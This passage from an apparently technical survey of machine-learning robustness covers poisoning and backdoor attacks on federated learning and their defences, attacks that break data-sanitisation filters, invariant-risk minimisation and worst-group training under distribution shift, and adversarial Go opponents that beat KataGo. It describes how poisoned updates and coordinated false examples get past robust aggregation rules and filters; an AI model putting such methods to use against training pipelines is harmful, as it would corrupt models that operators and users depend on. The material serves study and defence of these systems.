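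Krum selects this vector over the honest ones because the attackers' vectors are closer to one another than honest workers' vectors are. With 51 workers, ten of them bad, each score adds up 39 squared distances. An honest vector has a squared distance of about 200 to each neighbour, so its score is about 7,800. If the bad workers all send the same vector, nine of its neighbours are at distance 0 and the other 30 are at a squared distance of about 200, which gives a lower score of about 6,000. Even a single attacker can succeed. In a test with ten workers in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), Krum selected the malicious worker's update in 26 of 40 rounds.

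An attacker could also put the whole change of 10 into one coordinate, and Krum would not distinguish this from a change of the same size spread across many coordinates. Bulyan, a later rule, addresses this by using Krum to select several vectors and then applying a trimmed mean to each coordinate. A small shift in every coordinate can get past both steps.

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that exploits this weakness using only the bad workers' own data. The bad workers estimate the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate from that data, then send the mean plus z standard deviations. Against the median or trimmed mean, z must be small enough that a few honest workers lie further out. For example, if 24 of 50 workers are bad, they need two honest workers beyond them to make a majority of 26, and a table of the normal distribution gives z =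 1.75.

Baruch and colleagues tested the attack with z = 1 on CIFAR-10, using a network of about a million parameters and 51 workers, a fifth of them malicious. The network's accuracy was 59.6% without an attack. The attack reduced it by 66% under Krum, 52% under Bulyan, 45% under the trimmed mean and 28% under plain averaging. These are evidently relative reductions, which would leave Krum with about 20% accuracy. Plain averaging did best because it diluted the shift to a fifth of a standard deviation, but it is not a defence, because a single worker can control the average by sending large values.

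The same method can plant a backdoor, which makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a trigger appears. With 12 bad workers and a smaller shift, networks trained under the three robust rules gave the attacker's answer for 81% to 95% of CIFAR-10 images containing the trigger, a bright square in one corner. Accuracy on ordinary images fell to between 52% and 56%, which might not make anyone suspicious.

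In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) simulated federated learning with 100 devices, 20 of them compromised. Their attack estimates which way each parameter is about to move and pushes it the other way. Against Krum, one compromised device sends the largest step in the wrong direction that Krum will still select, and the others send near-copies to help get it selected. Against the median and trimmed mean, the compromised devices send values just beyond the highest or lowest values from honest devices. The table shows error rates for a neural network on handwritten digits.

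| Rule | No attack | Random false updates | Attacker sees only compromised devices | Attacker sees all devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Median | 6% | 6% | 28% | 32% |

Random updates had almost no effect, so a designer who tested only those would have thought all three rules robust. Robustness also reduced accuracy even without an attack. Plain averaging had an error of 4%, compared with 11% for Krum, which discards all but one of the updates.

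These results do not contradict the theorems. The guarantees for the median and trimmed mean describe how the error shrinks as data increases, but only up to an unstated constant. Fang and colleagues point out that this constant can matter a great deal in practice. Even for logistic regression, which the guarantees cover, the attack raised the error from 12% to 23% under the trimmed mean.

*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) later proved an error bound for a slightly modified version of Krum that requires no minimum gradient. The squared error is at most 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)) times the average squared distance of honest vectors from their mean. In the example, this allows an error of about 28, so an attack that moves the result by 10 is well within the bound. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) studies a variant, MultiKrum, which averages several selected vectors instead of using one.

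Fang and colleagues also tried a fix with no such theory behind it. The server tests how each update affects the loss on 100 held-out images and discards the most harmful updates. For logistic regression, this reduced the trimmed mean's error from 23% to 12%, its level without an attack, but reduced Krum's error only from 72% to 58%. They did not adapt the attack to the filter, so both results may be too optimistic.

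### Momentum and clipping

In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) found that some robust rules fail even when every worker is honest. They trained a network on a set of digits in which half the examples belonged to one class, a quarter to the next, and so on. The median and Krum treated gradients from the rare classes as outliers, so the network learned only the two most common classes and reached 75% accuracy.

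They also proved that an attacker can keep training from reaching the best solution, however long it continues, under any rule that ignores which worker sent what in earlier rounds. A small shift looks like noise in a single round, but over many rounds the honest workers' noise cancels out while a consistent shift adds up. The server can detect this only if it has information from earlier rounds.

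Their remedy uses momentum, a running average that each worker keeps of its own gradients:

mₜ = (1 − β)gₜ + βmₜ₋₁

With β = 0.9, the standard deviation of an honest coordinate eventually falls from 0.01 to about 0.0023. A constant shift of 0.01 stays the same size, so it is now more than four standard deviations from the mean. The attacker can use a smaller shift, but it does correspondingly less damage.

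The server then combines the running averages by centred clipping. It starts from the previous round's result v and computes

v + (1/n) Σ (mᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − v‖)

which shortens any worker's proposed move to a length of at most τ. Ten bad workers out of 51 can therefore push the result by at most about 0.2τ in a round. Clipping takes much less computation than Krum, which compares every pair of workers.

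With momentum and a suitable combining rule, training provably approaches a point where the true gradient is zero, despite the bad workers. The proof for clipping covers at most 10% bad workers, and its constants are very loose. At 10%, it allows a squared error 400 times the typical squared distance between two honest vectors. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to tighten the constants, so the theorem is more useful for explaining why the method should work than for predicting how well it will work.

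The experiments used more bad workers than the proof covers, with 5 out of 25 in most tests and 11 in one. On CIFAR-10, Baruch and colleagues' attack greatly reduced the accuracy of all the robust rules, including clipping, when they were used without momentum. Adding momentum brought clipping very close to the accuracy of training without an attack, and generally improved the older rules too. But the tests used existing attacks, and an attacker who knows the clipping rule might do better. *XFED* (2026) presents a poisoning attack on robust federated learning in which the compromised devices don't need to collude.

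The method also assumes that honest workers have similar data and that the same workers stay bad throughout. An operator can partly enforce the second assumption by registering participants. Similar data is less realistic in federated learning, where one hospital's patients may differ greatly from another's. Karimireddy and colleagues call backdoors in that setting an open challenge.

### Filters for poisoned training data

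Someone who controls no worker may still be able to add training examples, perhaps just by opening a user account. The usual defence is data sanitisation, which removes examples that look unusual and trains on the rest. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, worked out how much damage any attack could do to such a system. If an attacker adds a fraction ε of false examples, the total loss for parameters θ, relative to the number of clean examples, is at most

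average clean loss + ε · (largest loss of any example that passes the filter)

Minimising this sum over θ gives an approximate upper limit on the loss under any attack. The calculation also produces an attack whose loss is often close to that limit. Like Sinha and colleagues' certificate, the limit applies only to an average, not to individual inputs.

Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filter the true centre of each class. It removed examples too far from their own centre, or too far along the line between the two centres. With poisoned examples equal to 30% of the clean data, they certified an error of at most 7% for a classifier of 1s and 7s and 10% for one of dogs and fish. No attack they tried raised either classifier's error above 4%. But for a classifier of film reviews, only 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%, because the data had almost 90,000 word features, most of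 them irrelevant, which an attacker could use while keeping the poisoned examples near the centre.

A real filter has to estimate the centres from data that may already contain poison. If an attacker adds 30% more examples to a class at a distance of 10 from its centre, the estimated centre moves 2.3 towards the added examples, so they look closer to the centre than they are. The classifier of 1s and 7s was still provably safe with up to 5% poison, but with 30% an attack raised its error to 40%. Computing the certificate also requires clean data, and the loss must be convex, which excludes neural networks. Steinhardt and colleagues recommended the certificate for comparing defences at the design stage, not for guaranteeing a system in use.

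In a follow-up, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) attacked five common filters. Two use the class centres, as before. The other three remove examples with a high training loss, examples far from their nearest neighbours, and examples that do not fit the main directions of variation in the data. None of the existing attacks that Koh and colleagues tested could get past these filters, so testing with those attacks alone would have made the filters look effective.

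The new attacks coordinate the false examples. A filter that measures the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour cannot flag six identical examples, wherever they are, because that distance is zero. For filters that are harder to evade with a small cluster, Koh and colleagues treated each filter as a constraint and searched for the most harmful examples that satisfied it. One version first chooses a bad model that fits the training data well, then finds false examples that lead training to produce it. With 3% poisoned data, the attacks raised the error of a spam filter trained on emails from the company Enron from 3% to 24%, and the error on film reviews from 12% to 29%. These tests favoured the attackers by assuming they knew the clean training data and the test set.

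### How a coordinated shift gives itself away

Coordination helps attackers against Krum and against nearest-neighbour filters, but it also leaves a trace. Suppose a fraction ε of the points has moved by the same vector v, so that the overall mean moves by εv. The honest points now lie ε‖v‖ from the new mean along v, and the bad points lie (1 − ε)‖v‖ from it. The extra variance in that direction is

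(1 − ε)(ε‖v‖)² + ε((1 − ε)‖v‖)² = ε(1 − ε)‖v‖²

In the example with a million coordinates, a fifth of the workers moved by 10, which adds 16 to the variance along v. Honest gradients have a variance of only 0.0001 in that direction, so the shift is visible when the coordinates are combined, even though no single coordinate looks unusual.

This also limits an attacker who tries to avoid detection. If the extra variance must stay below σ², the attacker can move the mean by at most σ√(ε/(1 − ε)), which is half of σ when ε is 0.2. This limit does not depend on the number of dimensions, d, whereas the shift that Krum missed grew with √d.

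A server with few workers cannot measure the variance as precisely. With 51 vectors in a million dimensions, noise from honest workers alone produces a measured variance of about 2 in some directions. The shift of 10 would still stand out, but a shift of 3, which adds about 1.4 to the variance, would not.

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) therefore applies the idea to individual training examples, which usually far outnumber workers. The algorithm trains a model normally, computes the gradient of the loss for each example and finds the direction in which these gradients vary most. It removes some of the examples that lie furthest along that direction, retrains the model, and repeats this until the variance is small enough. The filter that Koh and colleagues broke did nearly the reverse, because it kept examples that lay along the main directions and removed those that lay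 outside them.

The theorem for Sever allows an attacker to replace any fraction ε of the examples, and it bounds the error in proportion to σ√ε, regardless of the number of dimensions. However, the guarantee requires more examples as the number of dimensions grows, so even the Enron data, which Steinhardt and colleagues describe as 4,137 emails with 5,166 distinct words, may be too small for it to apply.

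Diakonikolas and colleagues included Koh and colleagues' attacks in their tests of Sever, which had lower error than simpler filters on two tasks. With 1% of the Enron spam data corrupted, Sever's error was 7.4%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the simpler filters and 3% for training on clean data, so the attack still more than doubled the error. On a drug-design task with 10% corruption, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the simpler filters and 1.23 on clean data.

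For a convex loss, Sever guarantees a model close to the best possible one. For a neural network, it guarantees only that training stops where small changes to the parameters no longer help much, and the model at that point may be poor. An attacker might try to steer training towards such a point, and Steinhardt and colleagues could not rule this out for their own method either.

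## Invariance and worst-group training under distribution shift

A model's inputs can differ from its training data even when nobody is attacking it, which is most of the time. A hospital may buy a new scanner, or a driverless car may encounter snow for the first time. This difference, called distribution shift, should be easier to handle than an attack because nobody is searching for inputs that the model gets wrong. Two well-known principled methods have a disappointing record on distribution shift, even though principled methods should do well here if they owe their robustness to sound foundations. Invariant risk minimisation has done no better than ordinary training on standard image collections. Worst-group training does help, but rebalancing the data helps about as much.

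### Training on one kind of noise

Training a network on one kind of image distortion can improve its performance on that distortion without protecting it against similar ones. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) sorted ImageNet photographs into 16 everyday categories and trained a separate network on each type of distortion. These networks consistently beat human observers on the distortion they had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did little better than guessing on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel value by a random amount. The reverse was also true, even though the two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

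Training on more distortions did not make the networks robust to unseen noise. Geirhos and colleagues trained two further networks on eight distortions each, leaving out one of the two kinds of noise each time. Both networks did well on everything they were trained on, but they classified only 11% to 14% of images correctly under the missing noise. Random guessing gets about 6%, and a network trained specifically on that noise gets more than 70%.

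Part of this failure came from poor tuning. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) took a network trained on ImageNet and trained it further with Gaussian noise added to half of the images. They tested it on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with 15 types of damage, including blur, snow, fog and compression. Average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. Gaussian noise is one of the 15 types, but accuracy on the non-noise types also rose, from 42.3% to 47.1%. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed. Rusak and colleagues point out that Geirhos and colleagues had used far stronger noise. The results in the Rusak paper depended heavily on choosing the right amount.

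Adversarial training, which minimises the worst loss over small input changes, did worse than training with simple Gaussian noise. An adversarially trained network of the same design scored 29.1% on ImageNet-C, ten points below ordinary training, and did especially badly on fog and low contrast. Earlier studies had reported gains on smaller datasets, so adversarial training may not always reduce accuracy on corrupted images. But fog changes many pixels by much more than the usual perturbation budget, so the worst-case objective does not protect against it. Rusak and colleagues also trained against the most harmful noise that a second network could produce, a worst-case method better suited to this kind of corruption. Accuracy reached 51.1%, or 47.7% with the noise corruptions excluded from the test, only slightly better than training with plain Gaussian noise.

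### Learning what stays the same

Training on noise prepares a network for the types of corruption its designers anticipated. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues sought a method that would learn which patterns are reliable without being told. Their example is a classifier trained on cows in green pastures and camels in deserts, which may learn to recognise the landscape and then misclassify a cow at the beach.

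Ordinary training mixes pictures from different sources together, which discards useful information about how correlations vary between them. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass, and 90% in another's. The link between cows and grass varies by country, while cows' shape remains just as closely linked to the label. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) keeps the data in separate groups, called environments, and looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them.

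To make this precise, Arjovsky and colleagues split the network into a part Φ, which turns an image into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into an answer. IRM minimises the total loss on condition that the same w is the best possible classifier for those features in every environment. This condition is too hard to enforce directly, so the practical version, IRMv1, replaces it with a penalty:

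Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · ( slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1 )² ]

Here Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, Φ now gives the final score, and w is a single number that multiplies it. If scaling every score slightly up or down would reduce the loss in some environment, the slope of Rₑ with respect to w is not zero there, and this adds a penalty. The weight λ sets the size of the penalty, and at λ = 0 the method is ordinary training (ERM).

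### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on handwritten digits in two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that a digit's shape predicts its label only 75% of the time. They then coloured the digits red or green, with one colour for each label, so that the colour matched the label for 80% of the digits in the first training environment, 90% in the second and only 10% in the test environment.

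In a simplified version of the problem, the label and the colour are each +1 or −1, the score is c times the colour, and the loss is half the squared error. The best value of c is 0.6 in the first training environment and 0.8 in the second. The compromise c = 0.7 gives slopes of 0.07 and −0.07, so the penalty, which is the squared slope, is 0.0049 in each environment. If the score depends on shape instead, the best multiplier is 0.5 in both environments and the penalty is zero. Shape has a higher average loss than colour (0.375 against 0.255), so λ must exceed about 25 before shape becomes the better choice.

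In the experiment, the ERM network had 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in testing, while the IRM network had 70.8% and 66.9%. A network trained only on greyscale images reached 73.0% in testing, so IRM recovered most of the achievable accuracy even though its training did not specify that colour was misleading.

Choosing the settings was harder than this result suggests. *Fishr*, a 2021 paper on a related method, reports that the original settings came from 50 random trials, with λ at about 91,257 and a delay of 190 steps before the penalty took full effect. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose among these trials partly by accuracy in the test environment. Choosing by training accuracy would not have worked, because the ERM network scores more than 16 percentage points higher on it.

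*When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) found that the original method worked only if λ jumped to its full value at certain points in training. Adding batch normalisation removed this sensitivity, but on an extended version of the task the original method did poorly regardless of when λ jumped. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) describes tests of the original code on differently coloured digits. IRM never beat ERM in these tests, although a greyscale network did well.

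### How a misleading clue gets past the penalty

Kamath and colleagues found a fault that better tuning cannot fix. They reduced the task to two features, shape and colour, and calculated the exact best solution assuming unlimited data. In their example, shape predicts the wrong label 10% of the time in every environment. Colour predicts the wrong label 20% and 25% of the time in the two training environments and 90% of the time in the test environment. The table gives the average loss.

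| Method | First training environment | Second training environment | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with its full condition | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical penalty, very large λ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always answering 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The full condition works as intended, but the practical penalty gives a classifier that relies on colour even more than ERM does. The penalty measures only whether scaling all the scores together would help, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. In the common case, where shape and colour agree, this classifier gives a score of 0.96, slightly above the ideal scores of 0.95 and 0.93 in the two training environments. In the rare case where they disagree, it gives 0.29 in favour of shape, well below the ideal 0.38 and 0.50. The two errors balance exactly in both environments. Adding more environments does not help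 if colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in all of them.

The failure was somewhat milder in real networks. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits with these error rates, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearer when the network received shape and colour as separate inputs.

Small samples cause further problems. Kamath and colleagues took a case where the penalty should work and changed the error rates by half a percentage point or less, as a finite sample might. With a very large λ, the only solution left was a model that output 0 for every input. A smaller λ tolerates such errors but enforces invariance less strictly, and nobody has a principled way of choosing it. A variant from *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) kept its accuracy steady on coloured digits as the test colours changed, so some of these faults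 may come from IRMv1 rather than from the idea of invariance.

### How many environments it takes

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a separate difficulty with the full condition, assuming unlimited data. In its model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, while others, called environmental features, have a relation that varies. If the image is a linear mixture of these features and the classifier is also linear, IRM finds the right classifier only when there are more training environments than environmental features. A hundred environmental features would require at least 101 environments. With fewer environments, IRM uses environmental features, which it should ignore. There is even a classifier that uses only environmental features and has a lower training loss than the best invariant classifier.

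Nonlinear networks can fail in more ways. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that some classifier almost satisfies the practical objective and agrees almost everywhere with the best invariant classifier on data like the training data, but behaves like ERM on data far from the training data. If the misleading correlations reverse in that distant data, the classifier's accuracy there is close to zero. This does not prove that training would find such a classifier, but the objective barely penalizes it.

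Arjovsky and colleagues had anticipated some of this. Their theorem covered the linear case and required a number of environments that grew with the size of the model. They called this requirement pessimistic because two environments had been enough in their experiments. They tried but failed to extend the theorem to non-linear networks.

### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had co-written the IRM paper with two others, then ran the comparison that did most to lower expectations of specialised methods. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a shared test for methods that train on several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and must work on a new one. The first version compared ERM with eight specialised methods, including IRM and worst-group training, on seven image datasets. Every method got the same network designs and 20 random choices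 of settings for each test domain. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" concluded that carefully tuned empirical risk minimisation (ERM) performed as well as the best methods on all the datasets. On four of them, it also beat the best earlier published results by 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points. Those margins slightly overstate ERM's advantage, since most earlier work on two of the datasets had used a smaller network. The comparison inside DomainBed, the paper's benchmark, is fairer, and it suggests that some earlier gains came from the network, the image preparation or the choice of settings rather than from the specialised method.

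Choosing a method's settings is especially difficult here because the designer has no data from the new domain where the model will be used. Testing on held-out images from the training domains assumes that the new domain will be similar to them. Leaving out one training domain at a time assumes that the new domain will differ from the training domains roughly as they differ from each other. Neither approach works for the original coloured digits, because colour is a better guide than shape in both training environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a method is incomplete unless its designers also specify how to choose its settings.

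### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) has a simpler aim. The designer divides the training data into groups and minimises the loss of the group that does worst:

min over θ of max over g of E[ L(θ, x, y) | group g ]

Sinha and colleagues' Wasserstein method protects against any distribution close enough to the training data. Group DRO covers only mixtures of the groups the designer named, but those groups can be very different from one another.

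In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) tested group DRO on two image tasks and one language task. One of the image tasks, Waterbirds, uses pictures of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. A classifier that used only the background would be right 95% of the time in training and wrong about every waterbird on land. Its average loss may be low, but its worst-group loss is very high, so training with group DRO should not produce it.

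On a large network, however, the objective has almost no effect by itself. Such a network can memorise its training set, including the few waterbirds on land, so the training loss is close to zero in every group and group DRO has nothing left to improve. The network still fails on new waterbirds on land because it memorised the old ones without learning anything general. Sagawa and colleagues addressed this with regularisation, either a much stronger penalty on large weights than usual or stopping training early. The network could then no longer fit every training example, and the objective made it fit the neglected groups better. Accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points, while average accuracy stayed high.

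The result also depends on the choice of groups. If the groups are the two training environments of the coloured digits, colour is right 80% of the time in the worse one and shape only 75%, so group DRO still favours colour. If there are four groups, one for each combination of label and colour, a classifier that relies on colour gets everything wrong in two of them, so group DRO clearly favours shape. But to define those four groups, the designer must already suspect colour and record it for every training image.

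Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, minimising the worst loss over a set of environments leads to a solution that some weighted average of their losses could also produce. Giving small groups more weight might therefore achieve a similar result without a special objective. Badr Youbi Idrissi and others tested this in 2021 by either discarding examples from the larger groups until all groups were the same size or giving the smaller groups more weight. Rebalancing in these ways came close to the worst-group accuracy of the specialised methods, trained faster and had no extra settings to tune. It is a simple fix for a known imbalance and needs the same group labels as the specialised methods, so most of the benefit seems to come from knowing the groups.

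### More varied data

The strongest alternative to both kinds of fix is to train on more varied data. In 2020 Rohan Taori and others compared 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. Robustness to artificial damage, such as added noise, carried over poorly to natural shifts, such as new photographs from another source. Training on larger and more varied datasets helped in several cases, but much of the accuracy gap remained. In 2022 Alex Fang and others studied CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions from the web that is unusually robust to natural shifts. They attributed this mainly to the variety of its training images, not to the captions or the training method.

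*Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) offers a partial explanation. It measures how closely images of the same class cluster in a network's feature space. The score is the smallest distance at which linking all pairs of images no farther apart than that connects the whole class, so lower scores mean tighter classes. On three standard datasets, the average scores were 1.37, 1.78 and 3.31 for a network trained with ERM, and 0.54, 0.46 and 0.63 for a pretrained model. A new domain is easier to handle if its images lie close to familiar ones. This evidence is indirect because the score measures distances rather than accuracy.

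Pretraining also makes the old benchmarks harder to interpret. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the domains in standard benchmarks are poorly separated and that CLIP classifies their images accurately without being fine-tuned on them. The paper suggests that CLIP's training data may already have contained such images. If so, CLIP's apparent robustness comes partly from pretraining having removed the shift, which is useful in practice but tells us little about how a model would handle a new one. The paper therefore proposes a harder test, with larger visual changes and unfamiliar classes. The early comparisons of specialised methods are partly outdated because they used much smaller networks and datasets. But their main finding, that tuned ERM performs strongly, has held up, and *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) gives it as the reason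 for its own comparison.

### Whether the tests were fair

Defenders of invariance can reply that most of these benchmarks do not test what IRM claims to do. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves note that coloured digits are the exception among DomainBed's datasets. In the other six, a new domain changes how the images look but probably not how they relate to their labels; a sketch of a dog, for example, is still labelled a dog. Arjovsky and colleagues had already written that ERM has a good chance of succeeding when people label images, because the relation between image and label tends to be the same everywhere. They expected invariance to help more when the label does not come from the image, as in predicting a biopsy result from an X-ray.

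This is a good answer to the charge that DomainBed refuted IRM, but it also greatly narrows the method's promise. Many of the benchmarks have only four domains, including one kept for testing. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear model, three training domains would be enough for at most two environmental features. Real photographs surely have more, and a user cannot easily count them. Researchers can satisfy the assumptions by building the data themselves. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) does this for text by varying the strength of misleading clues across environments. But someone who knows the misleading clue that well can often remove it, as with the greyscale network.

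IRM's full condition is still a sensible description of what a classifier should learn, and worst-group loss is often the right objective. But even without an attacker, neither is enough when the training data contain too few environments, when nobody can set the penalty without seeing the test data, or when the shift is of a different kind from the one assumed.

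## Repairing Go programs after an exploit

It is still debatable whether DomainBed tested invariance fairly, partly because someone had to choose the datasets. Results in the board game Go are less open to dispute, because exact rules determine which moves are legal and who has won, and nobody needs to set a perturbation budget. Go also favours the defender, since the best programs are far stronger than any person, an attacker can only place a stone or pass, and learning to beat a strange opponent need not conflict with playing well. Even so, researchers found a way in 2022 to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, and the three repairs tested since have all failed against newly trained opponents.

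### How KataGo plays and how it lost

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo's neural network takes a position, gives each possible move a probability and estimates the chance of winning. A search uses these outputs to explore likely sequences of moves. Search is measured in visits, and more visits make the program stronger. KataGo learns by playing itself, training the network to predict the moves that the search ranks highest and the eventual winner.

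Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which in a game like Go is a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo, a real program trained by self-play, has no such guarantee. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for an exploit by training a separate network against a frozen copy of KataGo. Their attacker could run KataGo's network on any position, and so predict its replies, but had no access to its weights.

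The first opponent tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. Against a version of KataGo with a hard-coded ban on early passing, it lost all 1,000 test games. Wang and colleagues then used the same attack method on the patched program and found a different exploit. The new opponent lets KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the opponent's small groups, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

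This opponent won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo plays far above human strength. It still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer. More search gives KataGo limited protection because the search relies on the same network to judge the positions it reaches, and the decisive mistake can come long before the capture. Amateurs beat the opponent because a person can capture the small group inside the ring first. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

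### Three repairs and new opponents

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three repairs: training on hand-built positions that show the ring attack, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network architecture. They trained new opponents against each repaired network and compared the computing used on both sides. The table's last column counts all the training behind an opponent, including that of any earlier opponent it started from.

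| Network | New opponent's exploit | Network's visits per move | Opponent's win rate | Opponent's training as a share of the network's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair, June 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 / 65,536 | 65% / 27% | 13% |
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | 4,096 / 65,536 | 75% / 56% | 9% |
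| Nine rounds of retraining | Ring with a small group inside | 4,096 / 65,536 | 59% / 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Ring, with many stones left open to capture | 512 / 4,096 | 81% / 4% | 5% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Ring, after several opening passes | 512 / 4,096 | 91% / 5% | 9% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The transformer's figure is so high because the transformer had little training, while its opponent started from a network that had already received four times as much.

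### Hand-built positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent as players online found other rings. The added training stopped the original opponent, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network at only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the opponent further, it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

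By December 2023, KataGo had received more than three times as much of this training, but Tseng and colleagues still found a new ring exploit. They also found the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back but cannot, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both exploits to its training data. The ring opponent won 3% of games against the May 2024 network, down from 65%, and the gift opponent won 0%, down from 91%. Tseng and colleagues then trained an opponent from 2023 against the May network for 293 GPU-days (a GPU-day is a day's work for one Nvidia V100, a data-centre graphics processor). This used about 0.7% as much computing as training the network had, and the opponent won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

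The repair took little compute. If a third of a percent of KataGo's training since December 2022 went into these positions, they took about 60 GPU-days, a fifth of what the last attack required. Adding them did not visibly weaken the program; the May network was slightly stronger than the December one. But the developers could add positions only for exploits that somebody had already found.

### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

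For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues started from the June 2022 network. In each round, the network played 18% of its training games against the latest opponent and the rest against itself, until its results stopped improving. The opponent then trained against the improved network.

After nine rounds, the network lost only a few percent of games to the opponents it had faced. The protection extended slightly beyond those opponents. The retrained network had never faced the ring opponent trained against KataGo's December 2023 network, yet lost only 5% of games to it. Resistance to that opponent grew over the first four rounds and then levelled off.

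The ninth opponent, which the network had not trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. The final stage of this opponent's training took 1,005 GPU-days, less than 4% of the compute used to train the network. Two other opponents, trained outside the rounds, did well when the network had little time to search but won almost nothing at 4,096 visits. Retraining had therefore made the network harder to exploit, but not enough to protect it from a new opponent.

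All these opponents used rings, which differed in size, position and the shape of the stones inside. Tseng and colleagues judge that a person who knew how to beat one would almost certainly know how to beat them all, but the network did not generalise in this way.

Retraining also made the network weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the original network won 66% of its games against the retrained one, though the retrained one was still clearly superhuman.

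### Why nine opponents are not the worst case

Training on hand-built positions is a patch, because it starts from a known exploit. The repeated rounds are closer to principle, since they approximate the min-max objective of adversarial training, with opponents in place of image changes:

min over networks of max over opponents of (the opponent's win rate)

A network that solved this problem would be as hard to exploit as possible. But the rounds take the maximum over only the few opponents that training found, instead of over all opponents. Suppose there are ten kinds of ring, and the network loses 90% of games to each. If training against one kind cuts that figure to 5% and doesn't change the others, then after nine rounds, each against a different kind, the network loses at most 5% of games to any opponent it has trained against, but its true worst case is still 90%, against the tenth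 kind.

Adversarial training on images has a smaller version of the same gap, because separate runs of PGD end at similar losses. In Go, three opponents trained against the same final network won 4%, 5% and 59% of games at 4,096 visits. They had different starting points and amounts of training, and Tseng and colleagues could not predict which runs would succeed. Image training also computes a new attack for every batch, whereas the Go network trained against only nine opponents. Adding more would have taken a lot of compute, because training the attackers over the nine rounds took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times as much as training the defender.

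A poor search for opponents also misleads the tester. The networks from rounds five, six and eight looked robust because the opponents trained against them did poorly at 16 visits or more. The ninth opponent beat all three networks, even when the networks searched much longer. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier opponents had got stuck, much as weak attacks had made the image defences of 2018 look stronger than they were.

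### A different architecture

The third repair tested a theory about the cause of the weakness. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information from neighbouring points. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe that fails on large groups. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so it might not have this weakness.

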